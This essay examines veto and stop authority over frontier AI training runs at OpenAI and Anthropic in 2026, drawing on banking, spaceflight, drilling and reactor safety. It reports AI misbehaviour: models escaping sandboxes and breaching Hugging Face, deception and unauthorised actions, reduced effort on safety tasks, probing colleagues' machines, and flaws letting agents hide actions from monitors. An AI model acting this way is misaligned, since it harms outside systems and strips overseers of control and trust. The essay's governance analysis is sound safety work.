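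| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | Same as the August RL pause | A run that had not started | Until August 28 | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | The company |
| OpenAI, pause after September 20 | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and other tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Gap closed and further red-teaming done | The company |
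| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorised action in tests | Release only | Cancelled | None; OpenAI hopes to train the base model further | The company, with Saachi Jain explaining |
| Anthropic, RL environments | Alignment and security concerns | Higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Not clear | The company |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Not clear; the company said no incident was involved | Pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks | None reported beyond the delay itself | The company |

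No company has publicly attributed any of these pauses to one person's veto. This is weak evidence about how the decisions were made, because companies usually present decisions as the whole company's, and most of the pauses began before OpenAI published its guidelines. A chief scientist, for example, could have insisted on a pause in private. The closest to a named decision-maker is Jain, the head of safety systems, who explained the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation. But she cited test results rather than her own objection, and the decision was about release rather than training.

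The October restart came three days after OpenAI published its guidelines, and the three senior reviewers may well have approved it. The explanation that Asianet Newsable quotes lists tests and repairs but doesn't mention who reviewed them or whether anyone objected. Naming the reviewers would have shown outsiders that OpenAI had used the procedure at least once, without revealing anything confidential.

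### How a stop ends

The most direct way to end a stop is for someone with more authority to override it. Neither company has reported overriding a senior leader's veto in 2026, but a minor form of override is already routine. When OpenAI restored access to its long-horizon model, it added a monitor that could pause a session and alert the employee using it. The employee could then let the model continue if the alert was a false alarm. This is reasonable for a single session, but it gives the decision to the person who wants the work finished.

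OpenAI also described the first version of those safeguards as deliberately conservative, and has kept adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Some adjustment is sensible, since people learn to ignore a monitor that constantly interrupts them. But the conditions under which a model returned to use can then loosen without anyone deciding again whether it should be in use. A veto holder who allows a restart because the monitoring is strict would need to hear about any later change to it.

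A team can also narrow its proposal. OpenAI did this in August, when it kept to smaller runs while its largest one stayed on hold. In October it resumed frontier training without live internet access and gave the models stored web pages to search instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Changes like these make the training itself safer, which is a good reason to reconsider a refusal. They may also make a model's behaviour in training a worse guide to its later behaviour, because a model that has never had live internet access may act differently once it does.

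Other changes might satisfy a rule without reducing the danger. Altman said in September that OpenAI prepared safety cases before RL runs that it expected to increase a model's capabilities significantly, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. Under such a rule, a team could split a vetoed run into five shorter ones, expect no significant increase from any of them, and end up with much the same model. Reviewers could prevent this by asking how much more capable the model had become since the last safety case they approved, instead of how much the next run would add.

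Most of the pauses ended when the company decided that its new safeguards were good enough. Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training.

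These results strongly support the decision to pause, because a model in training might have found the same holes. They are weaker evidence that no serious holes remained. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. There could still have been a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice but the staff might not close in time. The agents that searched for holes were also OpenAI's own models. Astra has put less effort into tasks presented as safety research, so a model's failure to find a hole might be partly due to low effort.

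Even if agents made 300 independent attempts to escape and none succeeded, the test would rule out, with about 95% confidence, only success rates above 1% per attempt. At a rate of exactly 1%, all 300 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If a model with a success rate just under 1% then tried to escape 1,000 times during training, it would succeed nearly ten times on average. A company could state in advance how many attempts the test would include and what success rate it would accept, and a reviewer could then judge whether that was enough for the planned run.

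Outside testers could check the repairs, but they had not checked at least one set before the October restart. On October 22, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A reviewer who approved the restart on the strength of the monitoring would have relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the fixes worked.

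### Whether the restart standard is circular

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Critics object that this is circular, because OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate for it to resume. It had not published a standard for this when Astra approached the threshold. A committee could follow such a rule without anyone outside the company learning how safe the model was.

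When OpenAI brought back the long-horizon model, it tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the model's earlier failures. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it did not publish a detection rate. Because OpenAI had used the earlier failures to design the improvements, the test showed more about whether the safeguards would catch repeated failures than new ones.

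The severity judgements are debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before taking effect. OpenAI's label is understandable if severity means the damage done. Under Mowshowitz's proposal to count attempts as incidents, the same results would look much less reassuring.

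OpenAI's post predates much of this criticism but partly answers it. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so it has to learn from limited and closely monitored use. By July 20, several weeks after access returned, it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. The argument about fixed tests has some merit, because a pass mark written in advance might measure the wrong thing, and a company that met it could feel entitled to restart despite a new warning.

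However, the argument works best when a restart is small and easy to reverse. A few employees using a model under supervision can stop quickly, whereas a large RL run can change the model while people are still learning how it behaves. OpenAI could also set part of the standard in advance, without predicting every failure, by saying who outside the training team would judge the repairs, which results would keep the run stopped, and what would stop it again after a restart.

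Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, thinks OpenAI should do RL training only if it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. He complained that OpenAI instead takes it for granted that the training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, would accept some expected damage if it stayed well within what OpenAI could pay, and if OpenAI did pay. Heelan's standard is easier to understand, but it is probably impossible to prove that a model that is still learning meets it. Mowshowitz's standard allows for uncertainty but requires an estimate of the worst plausible loss, which is hardest to make for the models that most need a limit.

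The simplest improvement would be for the veto holder to write down the restart condition when casting the veto. The team would know what to fix, and the reviewer would find it harder to drop a requirement later just because the delay had become expensive. New evidence might still justify changing the condition, but the change and the reason for it would be on record.

### When a rival does not stop

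The developers' written rules also take competition into account. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the reduction and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous and limited how much harm its own precautions could prevent.

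This reasoning makes some sense for misuse, because withholding help from OpenAI's customers protects fewer people if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. It makes much less sense for training, because a competitor's careless release does not make OpenAI's sandbox stronger, and an escape from that sandbox would add to whatever harm the competitor had caused. The clause therefore gives a veto holder little reason to accept weaker containment during a run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite of the framework, and OpenAI could use it to limit the clause to release.

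Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

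That could be true of a long pause by one company, but it is less convincing for a short halt to one run, after which the company can continue from a saved copy. The argument also assumes that competitors are less careful, which each company can believe about the others. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the leading developers as locked in a race. She noted that they all say they want to develop AI the right way, but questioned whether the public could trust them to do so with a competitor close behind. She still thought OpenAI's decision to take more time in September was good.

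Companies can pause without a binding promise to do so, as two did in 2026. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments months after it had dropped its pledge. OpenAI stopped its most capable models in September and said this had put it at a competitive disadvantage, though it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom reported that OpenAI has proposed common standards so that a company that takes more precautions does not fall behind. According to Business Today, Altman also argued that companies should strengthen their safeguards without waiting for legislation.

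But these were short pauses that the companies' leaders supported. A written pledge matters more when the leaders want to continue and someone below them does not. Under Anthropic's old policy, an official responsible for enforcing it could have argued that missing safeguards obliged the company to stop, however close its rivals were. Under the new one, the chief executive could reply that the company need not stop because it has no significant lead. If OpenAI's leadership lowered the required safeguards and the training team then wrote a safety case that met them, OpenAI's clause could put its head of safety in a similar position. The head of safety could still veto the run under the September guidelines, but would have to argue that it was unsafe even though it complied with company policy.

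## Whether a veto holder can afford to say no

A head of safety who vetoes a run usually has to defend the decision to people who control their pay, staff and job. If those people can punish a veto, the holder may approve a run despite privately considering it unsafe.

### Who controls the holder's job

Suppose a head of safety thinks a run has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident. If they approve it and an incident follows, they expect a 30% chance of losing their job, since two colleagues also approved the run and would share the blame. Approval therefore carries a 3% risk of dismissal. If a veto carries a 20% risk, someone who cares only about keeping the job would approve the run unless the chance of an incident was at least two in three.

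These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is plausible. Blame for an incident comes later, if at all, and several people share it, whereas the person who cast a veto is solely responsible for the delay. Most people who take a safety job care about more than keeping it, so a company only has to reduce the personal risk of a veto enough that an ordinarily conscientious person will cast one.

Pay can discourage a veto without anyone making a threat. Stopping a run reduces a bonus tied to launch dates and may lower the value of the holder's shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing by July 2026. A senior employee with shares would have an extra reason to avoid a costly delay before the listing. Owning shares doesn't reliably make executives careful. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit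 Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the 2008 crisis if their chief executives' incentives matched shareholders' interests more closely, and some evidence that they did worse.

OpenAI has used equity as leverage before. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Such a threat matters most to the longest-serving employees, who are also the most likely to hold senior posts.

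The veto holder's manager also controls the safety team's budget. The holder needs analysts and computing time to find reasons for a veto. A manager who disliked vetoes could give the safety team less of both without removing the veto power.

Banking supervisors have dealt with similar problems. In *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for these supervisors, recommended that a chief risk officer, the executive who oversees a bank's risks, should not run any business that earns revenue or also hold another senior post. The reasoning is that someone who needs a deal to succeed will find it harder to judge its dangers.

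### OpenAI's three posts

OpenAI put safety under research leadership in July 2026. PYMNTS, The Next Web and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* all relied on one Wired report, so they don't confirm it independently. But Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave Wired a statement about the change, and a *Wall Street Journal* report that autumn still used Mia Glaese's new title, vice president of research and safety. Wired published its story on July 10, the day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so the reorganisation was not a response to the breach.

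When Johannes Heidecke left, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. By late September, the *Wall Street Journal* was calling her head of safety systems, without "interim", in a passage quoted by thezvi. OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent, or the newspaper may have shortened her title. The difference matters because the people who will fill the permanent job are still judging an interim head who wants it, and they would take any veto into account.

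Jain reports to Glaese. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, Glaese reports to Chen. The newsletter is a minor source, but its claim is consistent with Chen having written the memo that announced the change. If the newsletter is right, there are two levels of research management between the head of safety and the chief executive. Under the Basel principles, a bank could not give its chief risk officer a job like Glaese's, which combines responsibility for the work with responsibility for its safety.

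According to The Next Web, critics of the merger say that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Letting the team report separately to the board would restore some of that independence while still involving safety staff early in decisions, as Chen wanted.

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, is responsible for the research programme, so a veto would usually hold up work he had helped to plan. But Mint reported that he has publicly worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor, and a research leader with that worry could well veto a run. Doing so would probably be less risky for him than for Jain, because rivals would be eager to hire him and OpenAI would find him hard to replace.

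The head of safety needs the veto more than either research leader does, yet her place in the hierarchy gives her the least protection.

Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI's head of preparedness, has no veto under the September guidelines, although his job is to prepare for severe risks. OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in early 2026, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. A recent hire from a competitor, with a reputation outside the company, might find it easier to say no than a manager promoted from within.

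A rule against firing a veto holder would do little good if the company could abolish the post. OpenAI has often changed its safety organisation by moving or closing teams. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. These closures don't prove that OpenAI was punishing dissent, since companies close teams for many reasons.

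### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks offer the best statistical evidence on whether a risk officer's standing matters. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 large, publicly listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. The index included whether the chief risk officer was an executive, whether they were among the five best paid, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

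One outcome was tail risk, measured by a company's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index one year had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next, other things being equal. Those with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it. The size of the effect wouldn't carry over to AI developers, because a point on this index has no equivalent there. The use of relative pay is still instructive, because a head of safety who is paid much less than the research leaders may also have much less influence, whatever the guidelines provide.

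*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared US banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board with banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. During the 2007–08 crisis, the first group had significantly better share returns, meaning smaller losses, and a higher return on equity. More familiar signs of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had either no significant relationship with performance or a negative one. The risk officer's access to the board seems to have mattered more than the board's formal independence.

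Neither study shows that changing the reporting line would make a reckless bank safe. A cautious board may both give its risk officer more power and avoid dangerous loans, so the two would be correlated even if the officer did nothing. Causation could also run the other way, because a bank with few risky businesses can promote its risk officer without giving up much business. Measuring the index a year before the outcome only partly addresses this reverse causation, since a bank's appetite for risk can last for years. Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for its permanent characteristics, but a new chief executive might strengthen the risk function and sell the riskiest assets in the same year.

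The studies of bank risk officers measure outcomes for shareholders. A bank that takes fewer risks protects its owners in a crisis, so a risk officer can appeal to their interests. Much of the harm from a training run could fall on outsiders, which would give an AI developer's owners less reason to support a veto. Many risk officers also had no individual power to block a transaction, so the studies are evidence about the standing of a risk function and only indirectly about vetoes.

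US regulators nevertheless adopted something close to the arrangement that did well, requiring the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. OpenAI could apply the same rule to its head of safety without undoing the merger.

### How a veto could change who gets the job

Adding a veto to a post may change whom a company appoints to it. Executives can tolerate a stubborn adviser because they can ignore the advice, but they may be less willing to appoint the same person if that person could stop a valuable training run. A perceptive adviser who has to persuade others could then prevent more harm than a veto holder who notices little or never objects.

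Suppose an adviser without a veto spots 80% of dangerous runs and persuades the leadership to stop half of those, so the company stops 40% of dangerous runs. A more compliant person with a veto spots 50% and blocks 60% of those, so the company stops only 30%. If the adviser had the veto and blocked 90% of the dangerous runs they spotted, the company would stop 72%. On these numbers, adding a veto to the role does more harm than good only if it is more than about 76% likely to make the company choose the compliant person.

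The result depends heavily on how well leaders listen. If the adviser could persuade them 80% of the time, advice alone would stop 64% of dangerous runs, and a 19% chance of a worse appointment would be enough to make the veto a mistake. But leaders who listen that well probably also want a perceptive person in the post, with or without a veto, and leaders who would deliberately choose a compliant veto holder are likely to ignore an adviser too. The executives who told two worried employees that tests had to move as fast as possible were not easy to persuade, at least on that occasion.

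Advisers without a veto aren't immune to selection either. Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank, until it dismissed him in the mid-2000s. His job gave him no veto over the bank's growth. He later told Parliament that he had warned that the bank was growing too fast, and that his successor was a sales manager who had never worked in risk management. HBOS denied that his warnings were the reason for his dismissal, and an investigation it commissioned from the accountants KPMG supported the bank. HBOS came close to collapse in 2008. Parliament's banking commission concluded in 2013 that the weakness of the bank's risk function was a matter of design.

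A veto might attract better candidates, because a capable person may turn down a job where others can ignore them. Leike left a post with a famous team and the promise of a large budget, and complained about priorities. Someone like him might stay longer if he could stop a training run.

The strongest part of the selection argument is that a compliant veto holder can be worse than none. If a head of safety with a veto approves a run, colleagues and outsiders may take the approval as evidence that the run is safe and check less carefully, whereas the chief executive is still visibly responsible for the decision when an adviser keeps quiet.

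We can learn little about this from OpenAI's current reviewers, because Jain and Glaese took up their posts more than two months before the company published the guidelines. Jain's confirmation or replacement would be the first test. Choosing someone who had publicly opposed one of the company's decisions would be a good sign.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, none of whom had a veto. All three worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. According to the company, Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose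 reasoning people cannot read. He says he had permission to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from what he shared.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with an outside researcher, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. They and Greenblatt all deny leaking confidential information.

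The researchers give three explanations for the firings. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He called the firing "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

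Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. In a post reported by Financial Express, she wrote that the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It also said it valued their willingness to challenge ideas and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman said that using Signal was against the rules but was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company did not object to Wang's access in itself.

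Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI has not described the further breach, so they cannot check it, though many employers keep such matters private. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their own version believed. The timing fits both accounts, because a leak investigation and a campaign against less readable models would have involved the same few people.

They worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but on November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, as thezvi noted. That is some evidence against the idea that the company wanted to end outside scrutiny, though it doesn't explain why it fired three people.

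The case is weak evidence about how OpenAI would treat a veto holder. None of the three had blocked a run, and firing a senior executive soon after a veto would look much worse than firing researchers during a leak investigation. But the case shows how quickly the company can remove safety staff, and that a dispute about confidentiality can get someone fired even if nobody objects to their safety work. A veto holder who consulted METR about a doubtful run could also be accused of breaching confidentiality. Written permission to talk to the company's own assessors would remove that danger.

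The dismissal may also affect what veto holders learn. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise concerns. This is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company, but it is plausible, and the fear would be harmful even if OpenAI's account were entirely true. If Korbak's description of the meeting is right, the head of safety took part in the dismissal, and an engineer with bad news about a run would have to bring it to that same person.

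In their open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. If so, informal support from directors and executives did not protect them from dismissal, and a veto holder would be unwise to rely on it.

### What California law protects

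In California, an employer can generally dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid, unless a contract provides otherwise. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating in certain ways against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A head of safety is clearly covered. The chief scientist and the head of research probably are too, since they review safety cases under the guidelines and the Act doesn't exclude senior employees.

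The protection covers employees who disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

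Blocking a run is not obviously protected, because a veto is a decision rather than a disclosure. A holder who writes to the chief executive explaining why the run is dangerous has made a disclosure, and the company is not allowed to punish them for it. It could still claim that it dismissed them for poor judgement in stopping the run rather than for the warning. The holder would then have to show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. If they succeeded, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A veto holder therefore has a good legal reason to put every objection in writing.

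The threshold for catastrophe is a bigger obstacle. The Hugging Face breach was serious, but nobody has reported deaths or damage on that scale. A reviewer who blocked a run to prevent a similar breach might have to rely on a violation of the Act instead. Large developers violate the Act if they don't follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework covers frontier models as the Act defines them, but its processes apply mainly to models already released. The vetoes come from a separate set of guidelines. If OpenAI moved them into the framework, ignoring a veto could become a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, and the Act would protect a veto holder who reported it.

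An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, comes closer to protecting a refusal. It forbids retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. It also protects employees who report suspected violations, even when reporting them is part of the job, as it would be for a head of safety. But a reviewer usually objects to a run because it might go wrong, and a court could well decide that a run with a 10% chance of causing an illegal intrusion is not an activity that "would result in" a violation.

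Neither law would have clearly protected Korbak's conversations with METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Warnings that he and his colleagues gave their managers might be protected, depending on what the warnings disclosed.

Even a strong legal claim protects the veto holder better than it protects the veto. A court can award lawyers' fees and order temporary relief, but the company could appoint a new reviewer within days, and the training run might finish before a judge hears the evidence.

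### Terms that would make a veto safer to use

A company could write stronger protection into the holder's contract. A fixed term would help if the company could end it early only for a stated cause, such as misconduct, and if losing an argument about a run did not count as one. A veto holder with a one-year term would soon need a new job from the people whose runs they had reviewed. A single term of four or five years would reduce that problem, though it would also keep a poor reviewer in place for longer. Agreeing in advance on the holder's job and pay after the term would also help.

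Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal would let directors ask whether a recent veto was the real reason. Under the Basel principles for banks, which go further, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and removal of the chief risk officer and review the officer's pay and budget. The bank should also announce a removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. An AI developer would need to extend the rule to reorganisations, because a chief executive who cannot fire the head of safety might instead transfer the veto to someone else. Directors may also defer to the chief executive, which would weaken this protection.

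Publishing vetoes would make retaliation easier to see. If outsiders knew that a head of safety had blocked a run in March and left in May, the company would have to explain the departure. But publicity would also make veto holders more reluctant to use a veto, especially at a listed company whose shares might fall on the news. A reviewer might instead quietly ask the team for changes, and nobody outside would learn of the problem. A company could reduce that reluctance by publishing the number of vetoes and overrides once a year, without naming the runs, and by telling the board about each one immediately. If a veto holder left within a year of a veto, the company could also announce the departure and let the person add their own account.

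## What stop authority has done in other hazardous work

No AI developer has published an example of a senior leader vetoing a training run. People in spaceflight, offshore drilling, nuclear power and medicine have long had the authority to halt dangerous work, and investigators have examined several occasions when nobody used it.

### Challenger and the objection that managers withdrew

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because they feared the rings would not seal properly in the cold.

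NASA's launch approval procedure had four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, managers at two levels reviewed the certificates, and a conference of top officials met about two weeks before launch. NASA classed the booster joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal failed in 1985, the agency also placed a formal constraint on later launches, which someone had to waive each time. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. In effect, Mulloy could override a restriction on his own project without his superiors finding out.

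Thiokol's engineers had no flight data from below 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. In a call at 5:45 p.m. on January 27, the company said it thought NASA should wait. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, took this as a recommendation to delay and told his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert the next level up. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and later testified that he had decided not to pass them on.

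In a second call that night, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled but would not launch over the contractor's objection, according to an engineer's account published by the Online Ethics Center. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer privately. As soon as the line was muted, Jerry Mason, the general manager, said, "We have to make a management decision." He told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineers had no vote. Lund gave way, and Thiokol told NASA it could launch.

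Mowshowitz cites the Challenger disaster as a reason to give reviewers a veto. No engineer could stop the launch, but if Hardy meant what he said, Thiokol as a company could have. The pressure fell on the executives who could withdraw the company's objection, and they withdrew it that night. A veto would have saved the crew only if its holder had been harder to persuade than Lund, or if the rules had made an objection harder to withdraw. Thiokol's managers had no new data after the break, so a rule that let objectors back down only when the evidence changed would have kept the launch on hold.

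NASA could easily stop a launch for other reasons, and had called off an attempt on January 27 because of crosswinds. Instruments can show that the wind is too strong, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to argue from a handful of earlier flights. Lund later testified that they had ended up trying to prove the joint would fail, when a contractor normally had to prove that its equipment would work. OpenAI's August rule for urgent alerts puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but a veto holder with a less definite worry could still end up having to prove the danger, as Lund did.

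Another explanation is that NASA and Thiokol had stopped seeing damaged seals as a warning. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers came to treat the problem as an acceptable flight risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance", in which people gradually redefine anomalies as normal (NASA history volume, 2006). A veto offers little protection against this if its holder also approved the earlier anomalies. Reviewers could guard against it by comparing each new safety case with both the first and the most recent ones they approved.

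### The technical authority NASA created after Columbia

Seventeen years later, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the *Challenger* disaster. NASA's safety offices, for example, still depended on money from the programmes they checked.

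According to a NASA summary, the board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements "and waivers to them". Under such a rule, Mulloy would have needed an outsider's approval for each of his six waivers.

NASA gave this authority to individual experts called technical warrant holders. They did not report to programme managers and were funded from a general pool at headquarters. On questions of human safety, they had the same authority as a programme manager, and headquarters settled disagreements between them. This was weaker than a veto, but a manager could not overrule an expert alone.

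By 2006 a new administrator had begun moving the technical authority into NASA's existing engineering organisation, while keeping it outside the programmes' chain of command. Before a flight, the technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager certified that the flight met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied. OpenAI's three reviewers, by contrast, all judge the same safety case. NASA's division of labour makes it less likely that everyone will skip the same question, though the manager and the safety office could still miss a mistake in the requirements.

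The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the new system worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a 67% chance of completing the next 22 safely.

After a dispute over whether to send a crew to the International Space Station, board chair Harold Gehman explained why he wanted a permanent arrangement. In SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, he warned against relying on managers to step in once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed". The same concern applies to AI developers' rules, several of which date from the months after a public incident. Fifteen years after the accident, NASA was still reviewing whether it was meeting the board's intent, according to its council minutes (NASA, 2018).

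### A drilling crew that could stop the job

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well reached the *Deepwater Horizon*, a Transocean drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Under company policy, anyone aboard could stop a job they thought unsafe.

The crew were preparing to leave the well, which had cement at the bottom. That evening they ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to check whether the cement was holding back the oil and gas. Pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second pipe showed no pressure. One worker attributed the difference to a "bladder effect" caused by heavy fluid higher up, an explanation experts later rejected. The crew relied on the second pipe and declared the test a success. They continued replacing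 the heavy drilling mud, which helped hold the gas down, with lighter seawater, and the rig exploded less than two hours later.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) found that neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for the negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well's cement is holding, and that BP and Transocean had not formally trained their staff to interpret it. The stop authority probably went unused mainly because the people in charge had persuaded themselves that the cement was holding. A written pass mark, such as zero pressure in both pipes, would have made it harder for them to persuade themselves.

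The federal offshore regulator listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause of the blowout. Fear may have been one reason they didn't stop. In a survey of Transocean's crew a few weeks before the blowout, 46% said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The well was also weeks behind schedule and far over budget.

By the time gas reached the deck, the crew needed to disconnect the rig from the well. Coast Guard investigators found that command was split, with one manager in charge while the rig was attached and the captain in charge during an emergency. They thought confusion over who was in charge might have affected the decision to disconnect. An AI developer could have the same problem if an on-call engineer, a security chief and a veto holder each thought another was deciding.

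A 2013 federal rule requires offshore operators to let any worker stop dangerous work without fear of reprisal. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" can decide to resume work, and that decision must be put in writing. This makes stopping work easier than restarting it, which suits hazards that a junior worker may see first.

### Reactor operators and the automatic trip

Reactor operators in the United States hold personal licences. The industry's standard makes them responsible for shutting the reactor down if they think its safety is in jeopardy, or if a reading passes a limit and the automatic system does not act. Shutting it down in these cases is therefore part of an operator's job and takes no special courage.

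The automatic system can "trip" the reactor, inserting control rods into the core within seconds. Plants commonly use four sensors for a measurement and trip when any two read past the limit, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a false trip nor prevent a needed one. Suppose, as earlier, that each reviewer objects to 60% of dangerous training runs and 10% of safe ones. Requiring two objections from four reviewers would then stop 82% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. Three reviewers with individual vetoes would stop 94% of dangerous runs and 27% of safe ones. A company worried about false stops could therefore add a fourth reviewer and require two objections, if it could find four people who judge independently.

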